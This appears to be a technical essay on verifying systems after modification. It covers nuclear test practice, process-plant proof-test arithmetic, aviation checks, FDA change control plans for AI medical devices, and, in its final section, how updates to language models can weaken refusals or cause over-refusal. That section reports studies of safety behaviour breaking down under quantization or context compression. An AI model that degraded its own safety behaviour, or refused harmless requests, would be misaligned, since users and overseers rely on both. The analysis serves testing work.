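A nuclear plant can use a surveillance test, or the relevant part of one, as its post-maintenance test. Indian Point's procedure allowed this for work on a single pump. NRC inspectors may observe a surveillance test as an example of a post-maintenance test, but they may count it only once towards their yearly number of inspections. Under *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, testing after maintenance includes making sure that the equipment's surveillance tests are up to date and that it has not failed any. An up-to-date result is not enough if the test was done before the work. If technicians tested a pump in May and rewired its starting switch in June, the May result is still in date, but it came from a test of the old wiring.

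Several partial tests can also count together as one. The same document accepts "any series of sequential, overlapping, or total steps", as long as the plant completes the whole surveillance test within the required interval. Often this is the only way to test a system. *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing* (Lochbaum, 2014), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes a backup system that stops a reactor by pumping a boron solution into it. To keep boron out of the reactor during a test, technicians run the pump in a closed loop with a small test tank. They separately test the circuit that starts the pump, and then the explosive valves that open the way to the reactor. An explosive valve can fire only once, so even a complete test would not fire the valve that stays in the plant.

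Finally, a plant can count an unplanned event as a surveillance test if the event met the test's requirements, including its acceptance criteria. This applies even to tests that the plant normally may not run in its present condition. For example, if the grid fails while the reactor is at full power and the diesel generator starts within its time limit, the operators may be able to count that as a test they would not have been allowed to run that day. Under the NRC's inspection instructions, a known failure to meet a test's requirements also counts as a failed test, even if nobody was testing at the time. And equipment that the operators know to be broken is not operable, even if it still meets every test requirement.

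### Gaps between partial tests

Suppose the chemical plant checks the pressure vessel's shutdown system in three steps.

1. A technician applies pressure to the sensor and compares it with the reading on the logic unit's screen.
2. The technician feeds a simulated high reading into the logic unit and sees the light on its output relay come on.
3. The technician applies a trip signal at the terminals of the valve controller and times the valve.

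All three steps can pass while the cable between the relay and the controller is disconnected, which would leave the vessel with no protection. If the third step began at the relay instead of the controller, it would overlap with the second and test the cable too.

Backup paths can also hide a fault from a test. If either of two relay contacts can send the trip signal, a test that operates both will pass even when one is stuck open. The technician has to block each contact in turn to find out whether the other works alone.

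The NRC found gaps of this kind hard to eliminate. Its draft letter *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1995) proposed that plants review their procedures for any that failed to test all the required parts of the logic circuits. A review of the proposal for the NRC noted that such deficiencies were still being reported despite several earlier notices, which suggested to the staff that plants had not done enough to correct them. The NRC (1996) then sent the final version, Generic Letter 96-01, to every holder of a reactor licence, requesting the proposed actions and requiring a written response.

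One likely reason these gaps persist is that each procedure looks complete by itself. Someone has to compare all the procedures with the circuit diagram to see what they miss. NRC inspectors now verify that, where a plant relies on several tests for one requirement, the tests together cover all of it. A modification can easily open a new gap, for example by adding a relay between two tested sections of the circuit that used to overlap. The old procedures will still run and pass, so the change impact analysis has to include the points where each test begins and ends.

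Even test steps that overlap with no gaps can miss an effect that appears only when the whole system runs. For example, four shutdown valves may share an electrical supply that is strong enough for one valve at a time but too weak when all four trip together. Lochbaum points out that testing from A to B, B to C and C to D does not always ensure that the system can get from A to D.

### Adjusting equipment before a test

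If a technician greases a stiff valve and then times how fast it closes, the valve passes, but nobody learns that it would have closed too slowly the week before. The NRC calls this unacceptable preconditioning, which means changing the physical condition of equipment before or during a required test in a way that alters its performance and leads to an acceptable result. Inspectors look for it because it can hide the equipment's condition while it was on standby.

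Preconditioning can be an honest matter of convenience, as when a valve is due for both servicing and testing, and technicians service it first so that they only have to test it once. That test shows whether they left the valve working (its as-left condition), so it can count as the post-maintenance test, but not as evidence that the plant was protected before the service. A test before the service would show whether the valve could have closed since the last test (its as-found condition).

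Real events can cause the same problem. If a valve closes properly during an emergency on Monday, the movement may free a stem that was beginning to stick. A timed test on Tuesday will then give a better result than one on Sunday would have.

### How often to test a shutdown valve

Process plants choose the interval between proof tests, their equivalent of surveillance tests, by calculating how likely a protective function is to fail when a demand comes. Let λ be the number of hidden faults per hour that would keep the valve from closing. If the valve has just passed a complete test, the chance that it has failed *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when this is small. The chance rises from zero to λ*T* just before the next test, *T* hours after the last one, so on average

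probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × *T* / 2

With a rate of 0.000001 an hour (one fault in about 114 years) and a complete test every 8,760 hours (a year), the valve's probability of failing on demand is 0.0044, or about one demand in 230. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, group protective functions into bands called safety integrity levels. This valve is in level 2, which covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01.

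The calculation assumes that the yearly test finds every fault. Suppose it finds only 70% of them, because technicians close the valve at low pressure and cannot see whether it would also close at full pressure. The other 30% wait for an overhaul every ten years:

0.7 × 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 + 0.3 × 0.000001 × 87,600 / 2 ≈ 0.0031 + 0.0131 ≈ 0.016

The valve is now outside the band, although it may have passed every yearly test. About four fifths of the risk comes from faults that the yearly test cannot find. The average chance of failure over ten years is 0.016, but it rises to about 0.03 just before the overhaul.

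| How the plant tests the valve | Average probability of failure on demand |
| --- | --- |
| Complete test every year | 0.0044 |
| Yearly test finds 70% of faults, overhaul every ten years | 0.016 |
| The same, plus a monthly test that finds 60% of faults, all of which the yearly test would also find | 0.014 |
| Yearly test finds 70% of faults, overhaul every five years | 0.0096 |
| Yearly test finds 90% of faults, overhaul every ten years | 0.0083 |

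Extra monthly tests hardly help here, because they find faults that the yearly test would have found anyway. A better yearly test or an earlier overhaul brings the valve back into the band.

The failure rate in the formula usually comes from past test results, which preconditioning distorts. If greasing fixes half the faults before the tests can record them, the plant will estimate the rate at half its true value and may then test every two years instead of every year. At that interval, the formula still gives 0.0044 for a complete test, but the true figure is 0.0088.

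The formula also assumes that the valve worked at the start of the interval, which is uncertain after a modification. If there is a 2% chance that the new controller has a hidden fault, and no test until the yearly one, the average chance of failure in the first year is about 0.024, more than five times the normal figure. If tests before the restart find nine out of ten such faults, the average falls to about 0.0064. A yearly test is frequent enough for a fault that arises once in a century, but not for one that technicians leave behind in one job out of fifty. A periodic test therefore can't replace the test after a repair just because it is due within its normal interval.

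### Partial-stroke tests and real trips

A valve that stands open for months can stick. A partial-stroke test closes it part of the way, commonly 10 to 20%, and then reopens it fully, so production can continue. This shows that the stem moves, but not whether the valve can close completely, hold back the full pressure or shut within ten seconds.

If a monthly partial-stroke test finds 60% of all faults and a complete yearly test finds the rest, the average probability of failure falls from 0.0044 to 0.0020. A plant could instead run the complete test every 2.4 years and keep the average at 0.0044. But the 60% is usually an estimate from an analysis of how the valve can fail, because a single plant has too few faults to measure it. If the true share is 40%, the average with the longer interval is 0.0064.

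A partial-stroke test may be poor evidence about a new valve controller. Some controllers start the test themselves, without using the trip signal from the logic unit, so the test can pass even with the signal cable disconnected.

A real trip can give much better evidence, because it may exercise everything from the sensor to the valve. IEC 61511 requires plants to test the whole protective function and record the results, though they may test its parts separately and at different intervals. In practice, plants that follow the standard may count a real trip as a proof test of the parts it exercised, if their records show that those parts met the normal test criteria. The records need to show what caused the trip, when the signal was sent and how long the valve took to close.

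A successful trip doesn't prove that every part worked. Suppose the vessel has three pressure sensors and the logic trips when any two show high pressure. The trip succeeds even if the third sensor is dead, so engineers have to check the reading from each one. If an operator pressed the emergency stop, the trip may count as a test of the valve but not of the sensors. A trip on high pressure also doesn't show how the system responds to a broken signal wire, so the plant still has to test that separately.

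IEC 61511 is stricter about changes to the logic unit's program. Such a change generally requires validation and a proof test of each protective function it affects, unless a suitable review and partial tests show that the programmers made the change correctly. A trip that happened before the change can't replace these checks.

### Aviation checks that the safety assessment depends on

In aviation, a later check can be part of the original case for safety. The FAA's AC 25-19A covers certification maintenance requirements, which are scheduled checks that an aircraft's maker establishes during certification, usually because a latent fault could combine with another failure to endanger the aircraft. They become part of the aircraft's approved limitations, so an airline can't simply drop them.

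Suppose an aircraft has a main device and a standby, and losing both would be catastrophic. The main device fails once in a million flight hours and the crew notices at once. The standby fails at the same rate, but silently. If mechanics check the standby every *T* hours, the chance that it is already broken when the main device fails is on average 0.000001 × *T* / 2. Both are therefore lost at a rate of

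0.000001 × 0.000001 × *T* / 2 per flight hour

To keep this rate below one in a billion, the mechanics have to check the standby at least every 2,000 hours. Checking it every 10,000 hours would make the rate five times too high, and never checking it during a service life of 60,000 hours would make the rate 30 times too high on average. The design is acceptable only with the check, so the safety assessment has to include both the standby and the check.

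During an aircraft's certification, representatives of the maker, the airlines and the regulators compare the proposed checks with its ordinary maintenance programme. If a task in the programme already finds the same fault as a proposed check, and finds it soon enough, that task may take the place of a separate requirement.

None of this allows a maker to deliver an untested standby. The calculation starts with a working standby and limits only how long a later fault can stay hidden. It also depends on the standby's failure rate, so a modification can invalidate the check interval even if the maintenance schedule hasn't changed. If a new model fails five times as often, mechanics have to check it every 400 hours instead of every 2,000.

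### V.C. Summer's feedwater pump

The V.C. Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina has a steam-driven emergency pump that supplies water to the steam generators. A trip device stops the pump's turbine if it spins too fast. On 19 August 2025, the turbine tripped as soon as it started during a routine surveillance test. According to the NRC's *Virgil C. Summer*, an inspection report from December 2025, two parts that hold the trip device in place overlapped by only 0.011 inches instead of the 0.030 to 0.060 the manufacturer specified, so the device acted at too low a speed.

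The same device had failed in a similar way in 2005, and the plant rebuilt it in 2006. Technicians then tested its trip speed at every refuelling, and it passed each time without adjustment. According to an evaluation after the 2005 failure, the plant would keep inspecting the parts and replacing them as required during every fourth refuelling outage, but nobody scheduled the work. In 2014 the NRC warned all plants about problems with such devices. Staff at V.C. Summer correctly noted that one of their procedures already covered the matter, but did not notice that the relevant section was missing from the maintenance schedule.

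The speed tests were no substitute for measuring the overlap of the worn parts, which would have revealed the wear directly, and probably years earlier. One possible explanation for why the tests kept passing is that the trip speed can be correct while the overlap shrinks a little each year, and that a device with almost no overlap left may pass a gradual test but slip when the turbine starts suddenly.

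The plant also had a more recent warning in March 2025, when the turbine tripped unexpectedly during a retest after technicians replaced the governor, which controls the turbine's speed. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that staff did not adequately resolve the cause because they gave the event too low a significance level and so never did the evaluation that a higher level would have triggered. The plant now intends to tell staff to judge a defect by the equipment's condition, whether the equipment is in service or out for maintenance. This correction is useful because equipment is always out for maintenance when it fails a post-maintenance test.

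The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) lists the resulting finding, dated 2 March 2026. It was White, like the one at Waterford. The NRC still concluded that the plant had operated safely in 2025.

After the August failure, technicians repaired the trip device and the pump passed its retest. On 14 October the reactor shut down unexpectedly and the pump supplied water to the steam generators as intended. The turbine tripped again when it started in the next quarterly surveillance test, on 12 November. This time the linkage between the governor and its steam valve was binding. Some parts were worn or misaligned, and others, such as washers, were improperly installed.

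Dominion Energy South Carolina, the plant's owner, argues in its May 2026 letter *Response to Apparent Violation* that the pump would have worked in a real emergency throughout the weeks before the November test. It points to the success in October, after which nobody had worked on the pump. It also argues that the test is harder on the governor than an emergency. In an emergency, the pump moves about twice as much water, which slows the turbine's acceleration. The steam valve then only has to close until it is about 18% open, compared with 13% in the test. In the company's model, the turbine would have peaked about 400 revolutions a minute below the trip speed.

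The October start is real evidence, but weaker than it sounds. The plant's computer had stopped recording, so little data from the event exists. The company's consultants could measure how the worn linkage behaved in the test arrangement but had to calculate how it would behave in an emergency. The NRC had also questioned whether a binding linkage behaves the same way each time. The company answered that the pressure traces from the failed test and the next run were very similar. Two similar starts are somewhat reassuring, but they show little about how friction might vary over several weeks.

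Even if the company is right, the October start could not have replaced the November test, because an emergency that was easier for the governor gave less evidence about the linkage. If the plant had counted that start as the quarterly test, it could have waited until January to test again, with the linkage still binding. The NRC opened a second White finding on 29 June 2026, evidently about this failure.

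The plant has since installed instruments that record the turbine's speed and the pump's flow. NRC inspectors report that it also plans to log the peak speed at each start and investigate any above 4,800 revolutions a minute. These records make every later start, whether a test or an emergency, more useful as evidence, because operators can see how close the turbine came to tripping as well as whether it tripped.

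### Errors that were there from the start

Periodic tests are good at finding equipment that has stopped working. They are much worse at finding a mistake that has been there since installation, because equipment with such a mistake may give the same acceptable result every time.

In January 2014 the owner of the McGuire plant in North Carolina reported a design flaw in a power supply for the control rods of one of its reactors. Lochbaum writes that the flaw had gone undetected for 16 years, until it caused the reactor to shut down unexpectedly from full power. He asks why the tests after installation in 1997 did not find it. Without more detail about the flaw, it's impossible to tell whether a reasonable test would have found it, but it's easier to explain why it went undetected for so long.

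The formula λ*T*/2 applies to faults that arise at random over time, so more frequent tests shorten the time for which they stay hidden. A design error, by contrast, is present from the first day and causes a failure only under certain conditions. If the tests never create those conditions, weekly tests will miss the error just as yearly tests would. Even if each test had a 1% chance of creating them, 64 quarterly tests over 16 years would still have a 53% chance of missing the error. Testing a second, identical power supply in the same way would not help either, because it would have the same error.

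Mistakes in maintenance can stay hidden in the same way. In August 2019, technicians at V.C. Summer refurbished a circuit breaker for a cooling-water pump. The NRC later concluded that they most likely failed to install a small retaining ring properly. Plant staff tested the breakers of these pumps every quarter, but this one did not fail until July 2025, when it would not close because a pin had worked its way out of the mechanism. The NRC thinks the damage probably occurred five days earlier, when the breaker opened at the end of a run. The quarterly tests therefore kept the time without a working pump short, but they did not reveal the problem with the ring. Inspecting the mechanism in 2019 could have revealed it in minutes.

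Engineers who want to count a periodic test as verification of a modification should ask which mistakes the modification could have introduced and whether the test would detect them. Detecting a design error usually requires a new test under the conditions in which the design might fail.

### Who controls the date

Engineers can rely on a later test only if it takes place when they expect it. Under *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, plants may extend most test intervals by 25%, so a yearly test can take place 15 months after the last one. One reason given is that the most likely result of any surveillance test is a pass. That argument is reasonable for equipment with a long record but weaker for a newly modified part.

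The normal interval can change as well. In its *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009), the NRC, the nuclear regulator, offered plants a standard way to move most time-based intervals from the licence to a programme they control. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reported in *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* that more than 80% of operating plants had done so. It argued that extra reviews of such changes would bring little safety benefit and that unnecessary tests wear out equipment.

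Under the programme, a panel at the plant must approve each change and staff must monitor the equipment afterwards, according to the NRC's inspection instructions. If the plant's risk model includes the equipment, a longer interval must add less than one in a million a year to the estimated frequency of core damage, and all such changes together must add less than one in 100,000 a year. Before extending the same interval a second time, the plant needs at least three successful tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months, though so few passes are weak evidence by themselves.

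None of these safeguards ensures that someone remembers a modification whose verification depends on the old test date. Engineers can avoid the problem by making the test a condition of returning to service after that modification. The programme doesn't cover tests whose timing depends on an event, so a later change to the routine interval would not move this test.

### Conditions for counting a later check

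The following list is a summary of the nuclear, process-plant and aviation rules, and does not come from any single one of them. Applied to the new valve controller, with the yearly shutdown three months away, a later check may replace a dedicated test if:

- It exercises the same function that the modification could have affected. The trip has to start with a high pressure reading at the sensor, and a separate check has to show what happens when the signal wire breaks.
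- It takes place under realistic conditions. The valve closes against full pressure, and nobody greases or moves it beforehand.
- It has its own acceptance criteria, which the engineers write down in advance. The valve has to shut within ten seconds, and an instrument has to record the time.
- It has a fixed date that belongs to the modification. If the plant postpones its yearly shutdown, the test of the controller still takes place on time.
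- The exposure until then is tolerable. With a 2% chance of a hidden fault and one demand in ten years, the risk over three months is about 1 in 2,000, and someone with the authority to do so has to accept it.
- Everyone knows what will happen if it fails. The operators stop the feed, the technicians repair the controller, and the engineers look again at any other decision that relied on the valve during those three months.

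## Approving updates to AI medical devices in advance

The maker of an AI medical device can set acceptance criteria for a change before the changed version exists, whereas the chemical plant's engineers write theirs for a valve controller they have already bought. An AI medical device contains a model, which is a program that typically learned its task from examples. The maker improves the model by retraining it on more examples, perhaps several times a year. Ordinarily, any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA.

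A predetermined change control plan can replace many of these submissions with one. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Congress created a legal basis for this in December 2022 for all kinds of medical devices. The guidance now in force for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which superseded the December 2024 edition. The two editions have the same structure, and both include the decision flowchart and example scenarios mentioned in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025).

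### What a plan contains

One of FDA's examples is hypothetical intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms.

The plan begins with a description of modifications. FDA recommends that it list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. FDA also wants to know how often updates will come, whether every hospital will get the same updates, and whether software will install them automatically or a person will decide whether to install them. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

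Next comes the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four elements:

- Data management covers where new data come from and how the manufacturer keeps test data away from the people training the model. It also covers the reference standard, meaning how someone decides what the right answer was. For the monitor, a panel of doctors might review each patient's record and mark when the patient became unstable.
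- Re-training covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round, such as a certain amount of new data.
- Performance evaluation covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches hospitals, what users learn about it and how the manufacturer monitors it afterwards. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will verify critical safety features, such as alarms, after an update, and whether it has criteria for a rollback to the previous version.

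The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, of the changes' effects on one another, and of all the changes together. The obvious risk for the monitor is that a model that sounds fewer alarms will also miss more real emergencies, so the protocol has to measure both alarms and missed emergencies.

### Testing the retrained monitor

In FDA's example, the plan requires the retrained model to give significantly fewer false alarms than the original device. Its sensitivity, the share of real episodes in which it sounds the alarm, must also not fall by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. FDA uses letters for the values, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points.

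The test data must be independent of the data used for training and should generally come from other hospitals. They should also represent the patients for whom the device is meant. FDA leaves the size of the test set to the manufacturer, who has to justify it. Suppose this one contains 1,000 episodes of instability, along with enough recordings of stable patients to count false alarms. The manufacturer runs both versions on all of it and finds that false alarms have fallen by a third, far more than chance would explain. For the 1,000 episodes, the results are:

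| | New version sounds the alarm | New version misses the episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original version sounds the alarm | 860 | 40 |
| Original version misses the episode | 31 | 69 |

Sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 89.1%. But another sample of 1,000 episodes would have given a slightly different result, so the manufacturer has to show that the true loss is probably below 3 points too. Only the episodes on which the versions disagree matter for this:

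observed loss = (40 − 31) / 1,000 = 0.9 points

standard error = √(40 + 31 − 9² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.84 points

upper limit of the 95% confidence interval ≈ 0.9 + 1.96 × 0.84 ≈ 2.5 points

This is below 3, so the update passes. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the update without FDA reviewing the results first.

With only 200 episodes, of which the new version lost 8 and gained 6, the observed loss would be almost the same, at 1 point. But the upper limit would be 4.7 points, so the update would fail. A manufacturer with too little data therefore can't use the uncertainty to justify releasing the update.

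If the update misses a criterion and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged data file. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, likewise calls for a mechanism to block any change that fails its criteria.

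Even the successful update missed 40 episodes that the original would have caught. Deciding whether that is acceptable takes clinical judgement. Nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones, which could outweigh the loss, but the test doesn't measure this. FDA asks manufacturers which clinical considerations they used to set their criteria, and a margin of 3 points for a life-saving alarm would need a good clinical justification.

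### Changes that fall outside the plan

FDA continues the example with a retrained model that can also predict instability before it begins, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as the previous version. The manufacturer wants to advertise this new ability but must first make a new submission, because the plan contains no method or criterion for testing predictions. A true warning an hour early can look the same at the time as a false alarm, so the manufacturer could not simply reuse the old test.

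A change allowed by the plan can still need a new submission if it isn't tested the way the protocol specifies. In another of FDA's examples, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer does so, but has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. This takes the update outside the plan even if the new standard is just as good, because FDA agreed to the change only with the specified testing method.

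The manufacturer usually can't avoid a new submission by editing the authorised plan, because most changes to the plan need one too. If it releases a change that breaches the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and FDA can seize it or go to court.

### Agreeing on the test before the change exists

Acceptance criteria for a nuclear plant apply to a particular design, whose effects engineers can trace from part to part. FDA, by contrast, authorises a plan before anyone knows what the retrained model will be like. Retraining can change millions of numbers inside a model at once, and no one can trace the effect of each change. The impact assessment can therefore cover only a type of change, and the manufacturer has to test the finished version to find out what the change did.

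A change control plan resembles the FAA's old suggestion about settings within a tested range, except that in the FAA's case the company had already done the tests. The plan gives the manufacturer an agreed test that the next version may fail.

Fixing a criterion beforehand makes a bad result harder to excuse, as with the valve's closing time. IMDRF asks for criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful, which leaves less room to reinterpret the results.

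The disadvantage is that a criterion covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose the retrained monitor still catches 89% of episodes but sounds the alarm ten minutes later than before. If the plan counts any alarm during an episode as a success, the update passes. A reviewer who saw the results might notice the delay, but under the plan the manufacturer reviews its own results. FDA partly compensates by requiring the manufacturer to generate and keep the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. For the highest-risk class of devices, FDA must also refuse a plan if it finds that the manufacturer's manufacturing controls do not meet FDA's quality rules.

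### Using the same test set again

After a failed test, a manufacturer will probably retrain the model and try again. Suppose it makes a version that is really 3 points less sensitive than the original, exactly at the margin. With a 95% confidence interval, this version has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer makes ten such versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Littlewood and Wright found the same weakness in restarting a reactor test after every failure.

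Reusing one test set also lets developers learn from each attempt which episodes the model misses and adjust the training until it handles those. The score then rises without a matching improvement for new patients. Keeping whichever version scores best has a similar effect, even if the developers don't intend it.

FDA expects manufacturers to keep test data out of the developers' reach. If manufacturers plan to use the data more than once, FDA asks how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the data and the results, but it sets no maximum number of attempts. It also asks how newer data will supplement or replace old data. This is mainly so that the tests reflect current patients and treatment, but newer data would also help with the problem of reuse.

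A manufacturer could also tighten the criterion in advance. If it plans up to ten attempts and limits each to a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing, the total chance stays at or below 2.5%. The calculation for the monitor would then use 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the upper limit would be about 3.3 points. The update that passed under the original criterion would have failed under this one, so the number of attempts has to be set in the plan from the start. This correction accounts for updates that pass by luck, but not for developers having learned what is in the test set.

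### Drift through many small updates

Several updates can each lower sensitivity by an acceptable amount but together lower it too much. If the manufacturer compared each version of the monitor only with the one before it, five updates that each lost 2 points could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and with enough test data every update would pass. Comparing each version with the original prevents this, because the second update would already be 4 points below the original.

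Comparing a new version only with the original device isn't enough either. If early updates raise sensitivity to 96% and a later one drops it to 88%, the latest version is still within 3 points of the original but 8 points below the version hospitals were using the day before. FDA therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original device and the last modified version.

Neither comparison covers a quality that nobody measures, such as the delay before the alarm. The impact assessment has to describe the combined effect of all planned changes, but the manufacturer writes it before making any of them. IMDRF adds that manufacturers should monitor cumulative changes and confirm that the growing evidence still supports the intended use.

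Drift could also pass from one product to the next, because many devices reach the US market by being substantially equivalent to an older one. When the older device has a change control plan, the law requires the new device to be compared with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a separate submission.

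### Patients whom the average hides

An update can pass overall and still harm a small group badly. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 episodes come from patients with a rare heart condition. The original monitor caught 45 of these and the new one catches 30, so sensitivity for this group falls from 90% to 60%. Among the other patients, the new version misses 15 episodes that the original caught and catches 15 that the original missed. The update still passes, because the overall loss is only 1.5 points, with an upper limit of 2.8.

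In the 2024 edition of its guidance, FDA recommended test data that represent the intended patients in characteristics such as race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age. It asked manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they needed to evaluate, and how they would detect changes in subgroup performance after release. It set no general margin or minimum number of patients for a subgroup.

The main obstacle is often a shortage of test cases. If the two versions disagree on about 7% of episodes, as in the first test, the manufacturer needs roughly 300 episodes from a subgroup to show that the loss is below 3 points, even if the observed loss is zero. The test set has only 50 episodes from patients with the heart condition. That is enough to reveal a drop to 60%, if someone checks that group, but far too few to rule out a loss of 5 points. For rare groups, the manufacturer may have to collect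 extra cases, openly accept a wider margin, or leave those groups out of the update. Local updates make the shortage worse, because a version adapted to one hospital needs test data from that hospital's patients.

### Plans in use

The number of AI medical devices authorised by FDA grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI that changes after release, puts the number at over 1,500 by June 2026. It is unclear how many of these devices have an authorised plan. Researchers could count them from public records, since FDA names the plan in a device's authorisation letter and recommends a public summary of the planned changes, tests and performance requirements. These summaries may omit trade secrets, so they would probably be less useful for judging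 how strict the requirements are.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under its plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) as the original device. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before releasing the new version, the developers also had to show that it was non-inferior to the previous one in patient subgroups.

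These rules address several of the problems above. The fixed overall target limits drift, and the subgroup comparison can reveal a loss that the average hides. But if the original device had exceeded its targets by a wide margin, an update could perform worse overall and still meet them, so protection against a worse update depends heavily on how strict the subgroup comparison was. This is also only one case, and other manufacturers' plans may be less careful.

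Most AI devices on the market do not learn continuously. According to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock the model after authorisation and make later changes under controlled conditions. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests limits on how far the updates can go. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (January 2025), an official said that the guidance also applies to generative AI, which produces content such as text, but has no specific recommendations for it. Counting correct and incorrect answers is much harder when a program writes a different answer each time.

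Monitoring after release is especially important when the manufacturer alone has reviewed the test results. FDA expects manufacturers to track safety and performance as they make changes. Its own database of adverse events is little help in detecting gradual degradation because, as *AEGIS* points out, this is not a reportable event.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Such a system needs a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, and needs another after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by defining future changes during the first one and including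 them in the technical documentation.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to maintain performance", without a margin or a test set, and that might or might not be enough. If it were, the exception would offer much weaker protection than an FDA plan. The paper calls FDA's plan the most developed external reference point, so a manufacturer selling in both markets could sensibly use the same level of detail in Europe.

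Medical devices must also meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". A change that needs no new assessment under the AI Act may still need review under the device rules.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 set their start dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties.

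IMDRF warns that some regulators elsewhere may not accept change control plans at all, and that those that do may disagree about which changes need approval. A manufacturer could then release an update in one country while waiting for permission in another, and would have to monitor both versions.

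## What updates to language models break, and how to test for it

A chatbot contains a language model, a program that writes a new answer to every prompt. Its developers have to test many kinds of safety behaviour, meaning what the deployed system does or declines to do to avoid harm. For example, it should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and should direct a suicidal user to help. An update can weaken this behaviour even if nobody meant to affect safety. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests it used to answer.

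### Five ways to change safety behaviour

| What developers change | What engineers can trace | What they can find only by testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights (the numbers it calculates with), through further training | The training examples and the resulting version | Which answers change |
| System instructions, a standing text that the model receives before each conversation | Every changed word, and which products use the text | How the new text affects answers |
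| Filters, separate programs that block prompts or answers | The filter's verdicts on a fixed set of texts | What gets through when the model starts writing differently |
| Tools, such as web search or access to files | Which actions each tool permits, and a log of its use | When the model uses each tool, and in what combination |
| Settings, such as how far developers compress the model | The exact value, which they can restore | Which behaviour survives the new value |

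A test result applies to a model together with its system instructions, which are easy to compare line by line and which developers can change in minutes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported some regressions in how its Fable 5 model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by updating the instructions on its website, claude.ai. Customers who use a model through the programming interface (API) don't automatically get those instructions. Anthropic found that its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better with the website's safety instructions than on the API without instructions.

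In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to rate the reliability of a pseudoscientific statement. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website, but through the API the same version gave a score of 25 every time. The website and the API may differ in more than their instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the different results.

Settings can matter just as much. While a model writes, it keeps a working memory of the conversation, and operators can save space by storing each number in it with fewer bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 11 models with 1,894 prompts. Safety behaviour broke down at 6 bits in one model family and only at 2 bits in another, so no single setting was safe for all of them. The breakdown did not show up in the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

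A tool that shortens long conversations can have a similar effect. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) suggests this happens because developers train the tool only to preserve a text's meaning. The model can still interpret the shortened request, but the patterns that normally trigger a refusal may be gone.

### Why training has no local effect

To choose each word, a language model combines the conversation so far with billions of weights. Training compares its answers with the desired ones and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One small training step on an example A also changes the error on any other prompt B:

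change in error on B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size. The list g_A gives how steeply the error on A rises with each weight, and g_B does the same for B. The product g_A · g_B is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It is zero only if A and B depend on different weights or the products happen to cancel. Because most prompts depend on most of the same weights, training on a cooking question can slightly change the answer to a question about poisons, for better or worse.

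Engineers could calculate this for any prompt they already have, but users will write millions of others. A real update also takes many steps, and the approximation becomes less accurate with each one. In regression test selection terms, every test runs changed code, so a safe method would select every test. A change impact analysis can record what went into the training, but it can't show that any behaviour is unaffected.

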